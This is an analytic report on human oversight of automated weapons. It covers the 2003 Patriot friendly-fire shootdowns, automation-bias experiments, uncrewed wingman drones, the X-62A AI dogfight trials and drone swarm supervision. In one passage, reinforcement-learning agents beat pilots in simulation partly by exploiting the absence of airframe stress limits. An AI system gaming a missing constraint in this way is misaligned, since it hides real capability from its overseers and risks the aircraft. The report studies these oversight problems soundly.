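Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to destroy them. Like the collision-avoidance software on the F-16, it can act on its own while a person watches. The F-16's software works from the jet's own path and a stored map of the ground, but Patriot has to infer what a distant object is and which side it belongs to. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units misidentified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 and shot them down, killing three aircrew, although soldiers had the power to stop both engagements.

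### How soldiers supervise a Patriot battery

An engagement begins when the radar detects an object and the battery's computer starts to follow it as a "track". The computer compares the track's flight path with stored criteria for each kind of threat. The battery also sends out a radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The computer then labels the track on the operators' screen. The operators are supposed to add information the computer lacks, such as where friendly aircraft are flying, and decide whether the rules allow them to fire. After launch, the missile flies toward the point where it is predicted to meet the target, takes corrections by radio and uses its own radar for the final approach, as Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains. An operator can still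 abort the missile in flight.

The Patriot system has two modes, which differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends a target and the battery does not fire until a person authorises it. In automatic mode, the battery fires at any track that meets the criteria unless a person halts it. Hawley (2017), who had worked on Army air defence as an engineering psychologist for more than 35 years, described both modes in *Patriot Wars*.

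Patriot's designers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. This changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles that arrived too quickly for people to handle each step. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that by 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default. Hawley had argued in a 1992 working paper against relying on it, and recalled that he "got nowhere".

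ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Patriot and the Navy's Aegis and Phalanx as long-established systems that can select and engage targets under set conditions without a person firing each shot.

### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003 (early on 23 March in Kuwait), a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base. It had just begun its descent, at about 17,900 feet, when a Patriot missile struck it, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

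The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming directly at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

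The board identified several failures that together produced the mistake:

- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave its crew no warning.
- Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery did not have the codes loaded.
- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, not just the threat from Iraq, and a descending Tornado fitted them.
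- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

US Central Command's investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder. The British board agreed that a working transponder would have prevented the shooting, but it also judged the rules of engagement too weak to protect a friendly aircraft. The British explanation is more useful for preventing a repeat, because transponders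 will sometimes fail and a battery's procedures have to allow for that.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any further launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries' computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could be fired until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries under his command were set to engage ballistic missiles automatically, so the first available launcher fired. As the missile neared the place where its target should have been, its seeker found a Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White,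 died near Karbala, CBS News reported.

Neither Hawley nor the Pentagon's public review of Patriot gave a figure for how long the soldiers had. Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an incoming missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Hawley doubted that the launch crew knew for certain they had hit an aircraft. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight and that the soldiers had done what the Army trained them to do.

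The standby rule was a reasonable attempt to restore human control. It failed because a single order both prepared a launcher and released it to fire, and the officer giving the order either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

### Why the power to stop a launch was not enough

The crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute, which was enough time to fire but very little time to discover that the computer was wrong. They would have had to doubt the symbol, suspect a broken transponder and get an answer from headquarters through the relay, all without warning and after a long watch. Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence artillery, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question led to a review by Hawley's laboratory in 2004. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports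 that Vane worried about crews' "unwarranted trust in automation".

That trust came largely from training. The British board found that the Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but gave them little practice in recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, similarly described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack but poorly suited Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot units engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles.

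The Patriot's record shows how a system can look reliable and still be dangerous to trust. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But they engaged only eleven targets, nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18 per cent of their engagements were mistakes. With so few engagements, the true rate could have been quite different. Still, a crew who knew only that the system rarely mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile would have trusted an alert far too much. The Defense Science Board pointed out that with 60 Patriot units in the field, there were possibly millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to kill somebody.

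Crew members' authority to stop a launch is also of little use if they have no information beyond what the computer has. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen was the computer's conclusion, and without a data link they had almost nothing to check it against. More people were involved in the F/A-18 shootdown, but they did not prevent it, presumably because they were all relying on similar radar data. Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Pentagon already required "positive human control" of such systems, but he found that officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the controls was enough to meet the requirement.

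Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, put more weight on decisions made years before the war. He studied four military accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns, and argued that how procurement officials and contractors chose to develop software was central to the risk in each one. This fits Hawley's account, since the crew's trust in the anti-radiation label did harm only because somebody had written criteria that a Tornado could meet. But Ding's account suggests changing how the military buys and develops software, which better training alone would not do. The Defense Science Board wanted changes to software, displays and training. It also noted that investigators often had too little data to tell exactly what had failed. Rules on logs and incident records, such as those in the 2027 US defence bill, could help to provide that data.

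### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead to errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong output, as happened in the Tornado shooting.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on this in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer.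 The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. Their response to AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. Other things being equal, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least AI background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

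The pattern is plausible, but switching is a loose measure of bias because it includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so taking advice may have been sensible.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used the same task to test 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice themselves.

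| | West Point cadets | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials in which they followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials in which they did not follow correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent figures are shares of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, so the estimates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent better reflect how people respond to bad advice. These estimates also adjust for practice scores, so the cadets' greater skill at the task does not seem to explain the difference.

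The figures for ignoring correct advice are harder to interpret. They cover almost as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that they include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had no reason to change it. If so, the figures are a poor measure of distrust of AI.

Cadets also switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). This is a good habit if the description is accurate, but in 2003 the Army was telling Patriot crews to trust a system that deserved less trust than it got. Kahn and colleagues accepted that procedures that tell soldiers to trust an algorithm too much could cause harm even if individual soldiers show no bias.

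Neither experiment can show how often a trained air-defence crew would wrongly trust its computer, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did. The cadets were students taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit. They differed from the comparison group in many ways besides training and took the survey three years later, so the study cannot show that military education caused the difference. The design also left out errors of omission.

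The experiments probably understate the risk that crews will fail to check a system's advice, because the AI in them was wrong at random about half the time, whereas a fielded system is usually right. An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. A crew who have watched a system work for weeks may therefore check it less than a cadet who has just started using it.

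Constant false alarms can also wear down an operator's attention. The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical radiation machine that kept stopping with poorly explained error messages. Operators got used to pressing "P" to proceed, sometimes hundreds of times a day, and one unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

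### When people do worse, or have no time

People also fire on their own side when no computer is involved. Within a week of the Tornado's loss, a British Challenger 2 tank fired on another outside Basra, killing two soldiers, and a US A-10 attack aircraft hit a British vehicle, killing one, according to the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*.

In the deadliest example, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita contrast this with Patriot, because the Navy trained Aegis crews to rely on their own judgement and to expect equipment to fail. Trusting people more, which would have helped the Tornado, did not prevent this shootdown.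 Ding, however, counts the Vincennes among his software cases, so human error may not fully explain it.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) described a mistake he made as a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped, but he opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat. He is more open to autonomous weapons in the sky, which he considers uncluttered and predictable. Hawley, who spent decades working on air defence, however, called the airspace in which Patriot operates cluttered and ambiguous.

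The strongest argument for automatic fire is speed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to deal with one target. If ten missiles arrived in that time, a single operator would have six seconds for each. Hawley accepted that operators who supervised too closely during such an attack could be overwhelmed, and he did not oppose automatic modes as such. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons makes an exception for some defensive systems for the same reason. Patriot also did its main job in Iraq. The Defense Science Board counted eight of its nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

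### What the Army changed

After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to request permission. Hawley wrote that the decision in essence took Patriot out of the fight. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction was never tested. It was still in place when he wrote in 2017.

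The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure would set off a cockpit warning. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the encrypted IFF system, which had performed poorly in exercises for years, and adopting a Patriot protocol that gave operators more control over major actions.

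According to Hawley, the Army's most important change was to accept that Patriot can be wrong. It added oversight to firing decisions, built incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught operators how to question the computer's classification of a track. But it did not lengthen training substantially, and it kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they were fully proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when operators faced unscripted situations they had not trained for.

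## Uncrewed wingmen that fly with fighter pilots

An uncrewed wingman is a jet-powered drone that flies with a crewed fighter under the command of people in other aircraft. It may scout, act as a decoy or attack, and its supervisor may be flying a fighter at the same time. A Patriot battery, by contrast, has one function, and its crew only have to watch it.

The US Air Force calls its uncrewed wingmen Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) and is buying two designs. *Vengeance and Fury* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Air Force named them the FQ-42A Vengeance, built by General Atomics, and the FQ-44A Fury, built by Anduril. The prototypes are designated YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. Boeing builds a similar aircraft for Australia, the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which first flew in February 2021, more than four years before either American design.

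### What the pilot commands

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A drone in flight. The pilot gave general orders, and the drone's onboard software interpreted them and carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). Such an order might be to search a block of sky to the north or to stay ten miles ahead of the fighter. The software then chooses the drone's course and speed and decides when to turn.

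Crewed fighters had flown beside both American drones during the summer without controlling them, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). Those flights would arguably count as human-machine teaming under the narrowest definition, which requires only that crewed and uncrewed vehicles operate together. The Air Force will pair the drones only with the F-22 at first, and is considering the F-16, F-35A and two versions of the F-15.

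*Up to Speed* (Strauss, 2024) reports that officials stressed there would always be human oversight when weapons are involved. That assurance is vague, because oversight could mean that a person approves each shot or only that a person can stop one. A Patriot's two modes differ in this way.

### When the link fails

An uncrewed wingman gets its orders by radio, and an enemy will try to jam the signal. Many older drones respond to a lost link by circling or flying a preset route home. A wingman could also rejoin the fighter or carry on with its last order, because the software that interprets its orders is on board.

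It is hard to decide whether a drone should carry on after losing its link to the pilot if the drone is armed. Suppose a pilot has approved an attack on a radar truck and the link drops 30 seconds before the drone releases its bomb. If the drone continues, it acts on a human decision, but the pilot can no longer cancel the attack if a bus pulls up beside the truck. Turning back is safer for bystanders, but it shows the enemy that jamming is enough to stop an attack.

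The Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft that had lost communications from selecting and engaging any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The drone could therefore finish its attack on the truck but could not look for another target. Its designers must still decide whether it should finish the attack, and they write that decision into software that they can later change.

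### Two layers of software

Flight-control software keeps the aircraft stable and calculates how far to move each control surface to carry out a command, such as a left turn. Mission-autonomy software uses the pilot's order and sensor data to determine whether the aircraft should turn, and sends the flight-control software a series of commands.

The Air Force buys the mission software separately from the aircraft. According to *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (D'Urso, 2026), it calls this "software sold separately" and says it will make the software easier to update. *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the Air Force has chosen six companies to work on mission autonomy. A government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, specifies how the software connects to the aircraft, so that in principle one company's software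 can run on another company's aircraft.

The division works in practice on crewed jets. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent, a program that chooses the aircraft's actions, was flying an ordinary F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. Engineers had not changed the jet's core software. The kit passes the agent's commands to the flight controls, and a pilot in the cockpit can switch between human and AI control.

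An update can therefore change how a wingman behaves without changing its wings or engine. This is a safety advantage because engineers who found an error like Patriot's overly broad threat criteria in a wingman could correct it across the fleet. But an update could also introduce such an error into every aircraft that receives it.

A lower layer of software can limit the damage by overriding dangerous commands, whichever company's agent sends them. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a version based on control barrier functions, which are mathematical rules that tighten as an aircraft nears a limit. A simple rule might cap the aircraft's descent rate, in metres per second, at a tenth of its height in metres above a minimum altitude. At 1,000 metres above the minimum it could descend at up to 100 metres per second, at 100 metres it could descend at up to 10, and at the minimum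 it could not descend at all. The aircraft won't go below the minimum, whatever dive an agent requests.

A real jet cannot change its rate of descent instantly, so a practical version must be more complicated. The paper's version blends the pilot's inputs with those of a backup controller. In September 2024 it passed all 14 test points on a modified F-16, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human flew those tests, but the method is also meant for autonomous aircraft.

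Such a rule works because the aircraft can measure its own height, speed and acceleration. No instrument on board measures whether the vehicle below is a legitimate target, so guardrails protect the aircraft and nearby aircraft much better than they protect people on the ground. The lower layer can also fail, as when an autopilot fault caused the YFQ-42 to crash.

### AI dogfights in the X-62A

Most of the public evidence on AI-flown air combat comes from the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. DARPA and the Air Force Test Pilot School used it to test whether software that had learned to fight by trial and error could fly a real jet safely.

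The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good ones. They fought billions of simulated engagements and came to beat human pilots consistently, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The simulations had no rule against overstressing the airframe. A pilot who has to stay within structural limits is at a disadvantage against a program that doesn't, so those early wins are weak evidence of the agents' skill. The team added structural limits before the agents flew the real aircraft.

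The X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and engineers reprogrammed its AI agents almost daily, according to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. In September 2023 it flew against a crewed F-16. The AI flew defensively at first and later attacked, and the jets finally made nose-to-nose passes, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*).

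Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI at any time and never had to during the dogfights, which is encouraging. In the closest passes, though, this option probably did less to keep the flights safe than the simulations and the gradual build-up from easier manoeuvres. If the jets were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they would have covered 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, which is very little time to notice an error and correct it.

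The trials were a success as a test of safe flying. It is unclear how well the AI fought, because Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, said the results were classified. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, argued that dogfighting was only a convenient first problem and that the lessons would apply to any task given to an autonomous system. That seems right for engineering lessons, such as how to load a new agent and keep it within limits, but it is less convincing for choosing targets, since everyone in the trial knew which aircraft was the opponent.

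*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also pointed out that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries, and that it flew only air-to-air missions.

The Air Force has since dealt with part of this. In April 2026, agents on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the jet towards another aircraft (Bennet, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*). *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that they made 27 intercepts in eight flights. The same series of trials included an agent from an outside company and tested software meant to keep autonomous systems within limits set by the operator.

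A larger gap is that wingmen will mostly fight at long range. Both American designs have fired the AIM-120, a radar-guided missile that pilots use mainly against aircraft too far away to see. AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, and the next step is combat beyond it, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. At long range, identifying a radar contact is harder than flying the jet, and identification is where the Patriot crews went wrong. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who ran DARPA's follow-on programme until July 2026, acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI in real war. Wingmen also have no cockpit, so they cannot carry the safety pilot who made the trials acceptable.

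### One missile shot, step by step

In the clearest public example of a wingman using a weapon, an Australian MQ-28 shot down a target drone with an AIM-120 missile in December 2025. It worked with an F/A-18F fighter and an E-7A Wedgetail, a radar aircraft whose crew manage air battles from consoles. The table follows Boeing's account of the flight and adds the planning stage.

| Step | Who or what did it | Human decision? |
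| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the drone's load, the area and the rules for firing | Planners, before take-off | Yes |
| Take charge of the drone, including its safety and any shot | An operator aboard the E-7A | Yes |
| Identify and track the target | The F/A-18F, with its crew | Yes |
| Pass the target's position to all three aircraft | Data links | No |
| Move into position to fire | The MQ-28 | No |
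| Authorise the shot | The operator aboard the E-7A | Yes |
| Launch the missile and fly it to the target | The MQ-28 and the missile | No |

A person approved the target before the weapon left the aircraft, so a human was "in the loop" by any normal definition. The people involved also had better information than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because a crewed fighter was tracking the target with its own sensors. But this was a planned trial with one expected target. In a battle with a dozen contacts, the operator might have a few seconds for each and no second sensor to check the first against.

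The American shots tested less. The YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 at a digital target over the Mojave Desert in July 2026, and the YFQ-42A did the same in November, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). A digital target exists only as data, so these shots show that the drone can accept a firing command and release a missile cleanly, but not that it can hit anything. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that earlier flights with dummy weapons had checked the aircraft's handling, its data link with the missile and whether it carried out operator commands precisely.

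### How many drones one pilot can manage

The Air Force's 2023 planning figure of 1,000 wingmen assumed two for each of 500 fighters. The October 2026 flight could not test that ratio because the F-22 pilot directed only one drone. The 2016 British trials are better evidence of how many systems one person can manage, since they had four or five to one operator, but that operator presumably wasn't also flying a fighter.

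Researchers who study robot operators use a simple estimate, called fan-out, of how many robots one person can manage. They divide the time a robot can be left alone by the time each check takes, then add one. If a drone can fly unattended for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one person can manage six drones.

Now suppose the person is a pilot who spends 60 per cent of the time flying, watching for threats and talking on the radio. That leaves 24 seconds in each minute, enough for two drones. If a fight begins and each drone needs 10 seconds of attention in every 20, the pilot has only 8 of those seconds free and cannot properly supervise even one drone. These numbers are invented, but they show why a single figure for "drones per pilot" is not very meaningful. A ratio that works on the way to the fight may fail during it, when supervision matters most.

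Better autonomy lets a pilot direct more drones because each one can be left alone for longer. But a pilot who checks a drone less often will be slower to notice a mistake. Trust also reduces how often pilots check. A pilot who distrusts a wingman will keep checking it and have less time for everything else, while one who trusts it too much may repeat the Patriot crews' mistake. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that General Mark Kelly, who used to head the Air Force's combat command, insisted that fighter pilots must be fully satisfied that wingmen are safe before the service buys thousands of them. Otherwise, he said, the pilots would resist the technology.

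The Australian test suggests another answer, giving control of the drone to someone who isn't piloting an aircraft. The E-7A operator handled the firing decision and left the fighter crew to find the target. This probably reduces the crew's workload, but the drone then depends on a link to a large radar aircraft that has to stay well back from the enemy. Managing dozens of drones at once is a different problem, because the operator has to direct them as a group.

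### Production ahead of the tests

The American programme has moved very quickly.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 27 August 2025 | YFQ-42A first flies |
| 31 October 2025 | YFQ-44A first flies |
| April 2026 | A YFQ-42 crashes |
| June 2026 | The Air Force orders both designs into production |
| July 2026 | YFQ-44A fires its first missile |
| Early October 2026 | An F-22 pilot directs a YFQ-44A |
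| November 2026 | YFQ-42A fires its first missile |
| December 2026 | Both designs are due to take part in Emerald Flag, a test exercise |

The Air Force ordered production before either drone had fired a missile and about four months before an F-22 pilot directed one of the drones in flight. According to D'Urso's report on the awards, the Air Force said the contracts came months early because both aircraft had already met demanding mission requirements. Buying the software separately makes the early order easier to defend. If the airframe is sound, the factory can start while engineers are still improving how the drone behaves. The risk is that the Air Force ends up with hundreds of aircraft and strong pressure to declare the software ready.

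The planned fleet has also grown. In June the goal was more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. By September it had risen to at least 500 by 2032, according to Trevithick's *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (2026). If the Air Force only just met the first target, it would need roughly 350 more aircraft in the following two or three years to meet the second. Its fiscal 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million for the programme and another $150 million for advance procurement, DefenseScoop reported.

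Australia is moving more slowly. It expects to have 10 operational Ghost Bats by 2028, seven years after the first flight (Arthur, 2026, *Australia prepares for next batch of 'Ghost Bat' warplane buddy drones*).

Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the American aircraft are ready. An Air Force spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the service would give only limited details of Emerald Flag afterwards, and declined to discuss the test plans or goals. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of situations in which the aircraft make mistakes would help an enemy. But as a result, the public record consists mostly of successful tests announced by the Air Force and the manufacturers.

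### One aircraft, several roles

On Monday, an FQ-42A might carry only sensors and send back what it detects. On Tuesday, the same aircraft might fly ahead of the fighters as a decoy, so that the enemy switches on its radars and reveals where they are. On Wednesday, it might have two missiles in its weapons bay. Because the airframe is the same, an approval that covers "the FQ-42A" covers all three flights, even though a mistake that would have produced only a bad report on Monday could kill someone on Wednesday.

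The load, at least, has to be physically attached, but it can be hard to see from outside. The Fury carries its weapons under the wings, while the Vengeance can carry them internally, which keeps its radar signature small. D'Urso reports in *Boeing Unveils New Capabilities for MQ-28 Ghost Bat* (2026) that Boeing plans to add internal bays to the MQ-28 Ghost Bat too. The Ghost Bat's role has already expanded. It dropped its first bomb less than a year after firing its first missile, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026).

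A software change is even harder to see. With the same missiles on board, one version might wait for an operator to choose each target, while another might choose targets itself within an area. Under US policy, only the second would be an autonomous weapon system. News reports that call these aircraft "semi-autonomous" don't show which kind they are, because the reports are usually describing how the drone flies, while the policy term concerns who selects the target.

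Officials could address this by approving each combination of aircraft, load and software, much as airworthiness authorities approve an aircraft in a particular configuration, but there would be many combinations to approve. Two aircraft, three kinds of load and six companies' software would make 36. If each company updated its software four times a year, officials would face 144 approvals annually, and they would either delay the updates or approve them with little scrutiny.

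A more workable rule would require a new approval only when an update affects how the drone identifies targets, when it may fire, or what it does after losing its link. Officials could then quickly let through an update that only improves fuel-saving routes. The rule is easy to apply to software written line by line, because engineers can point to what they changed. It is much harder to apply to agents like those on the X-62A, because retraining to improve one manoeuvre can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. The Air Force would have to test the whole agent again to find out whether the update was minor.

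## Drone swarms, from reconnaissance to attack

A fighter pilot can give separate orders to two wingmen, but nobody can do that for fifty aircraft. The operator of a drone swarm therefore gives the whole group an order, such as "search this valley", and software works out where each drone goes.

Sweden showed a simple example in January 2025, when ten quadcopters took off together and relayed video of snowy forest to operators on the ground (Gosselin-Malo, 2025, *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*).

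### How a swarm divides up a search

Suppose ten reconnaissance drones have to search an area divided into 40 squares, and a drone needs one minute for each square. If each drone had its own pilot, a commander might give each pilot four squares, and the search would take four minutes. If two drones crashed after the first minute, six squares would stay unsearched until somebody noticed and reassigned them.

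A swarm can recover from the loss by itself. Each drone follows a few local rules, which depend only on its own position and on messages from the other drones:

- Stay at least 30 metres from the nearest drone.
- Claim the nearest free square and tell the others.
- After searching a square, mark it and anything found there on a shared map.
- If a drone goes silent, treat its unfinished squares as free.

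After the two crashes, the eight remaining drones need four more minutes to search the last 30 squares. The search takes five minutes instead of four and leaves no gaps. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, calls this ability "self-healing" and gives the similar example of a mapping swarm whose members take over a lost drone's area.

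None of these rules describes the whole search, which emerges from many small interactions. This makes a swarm harder to test than an autopilot. Engineers can check every rule and still not know what forty drones will do when half of their messages are lost. If jamming blocks the messages, two drones may claim the same square. That wastes a minute in a search, but among armed drones the same fault could send two weapons at one target. Drones can also spread mistakes by sharing information. If one drone's software labels a tractor as a missile launcher, the label goes onto the map that all the others use.

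In practice, swarms usually combine local rules with some central control. People disagree about what counts as a swarm. The Australian article limits the word to groups of one type of machine. The largest American trials mixed aircraft with ground robots, so they did not involve a swarm by that definition.

### How many drones one person can supervise

By the same fan-out estimate used for wingmen, one person can supervise seven drones if each can fly unattended for 60 seconds and each check takes 10 seconds (60 divided by 10, plus one). The operator checks the first drone, spends 60 seconds checking the other six, and returns to the first just as it needs attention again.

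Seven is the upper limit because seven drones take up all of the operator's time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed out that the formula ignores the time drones spend waiting for help. A drone may wait because another needs help at the same time, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it is in trouble. They added this waiting time to the time for each check. If a drone waits 10 seconds on average, the estimate falls from seven drones to four (60 divided by 20, plus one).

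Cummings and Mitchell found in simulations that waiting cut the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67 per cent, and by 36 per cent even when the drones were highly automated and the operator stepped in only for exceptions. They also cited several studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the example, an operator with five drones is just over that limit.

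Perkins, Johnson and colleagues found in *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) that the two most common formulas overestimate how many robots one person can manage, partly because people misjudge how long a robot can operate unattended. In an early experiment by Olsen and Wood, the number of robots per person levelled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), although they thought the number depended heavily on the task.

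If an operator checks 100 drones one at a time and spends 10 seconds on each, every drone flies unattended for 990 seconds, or sixteen and a half minutes, between checks. Many small quadcopters need a new battery after about that long, so the operator would check each one about once per flight, which is close to not supervising the swarm.

An operator can get around this by supervising groups. If 98 drones fly in seven groups of 14, and a group needs no more attention than a single drone did, one person can manage all of them. But a group will need much more than 10 seconds of attention if one drone has crashed, another is stuck behind a building and a third has found something.

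The size of a swarm also changes as drones crash, land or join. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and asked which colour of drone had vanished. Small changes in swarm size between clips made little difference to accuracy, but people did worse when the swarm suddenly grew by eight or more drones. Hunt and colleagues acknowledged that the task is artificial, because software could flag most missing drones. They expected real operators to spend more time assigning tasks and handling new problems.

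### What DARPA's OFFSET trials found

The best public evidence on large swarms comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that ran six field experiments between 2017 and 2021. It aimed to support small infantry units in cities with up to 250 air and ground robots (DARPA, *OFFSET Swarm Systems Integrators Demonstrate Tactics to Conduct Urban Raid*, 2020). Two teams, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, brought more than 300 vehicles to the final experiment at Fort Campbell (DARPA, *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment*, 2021).

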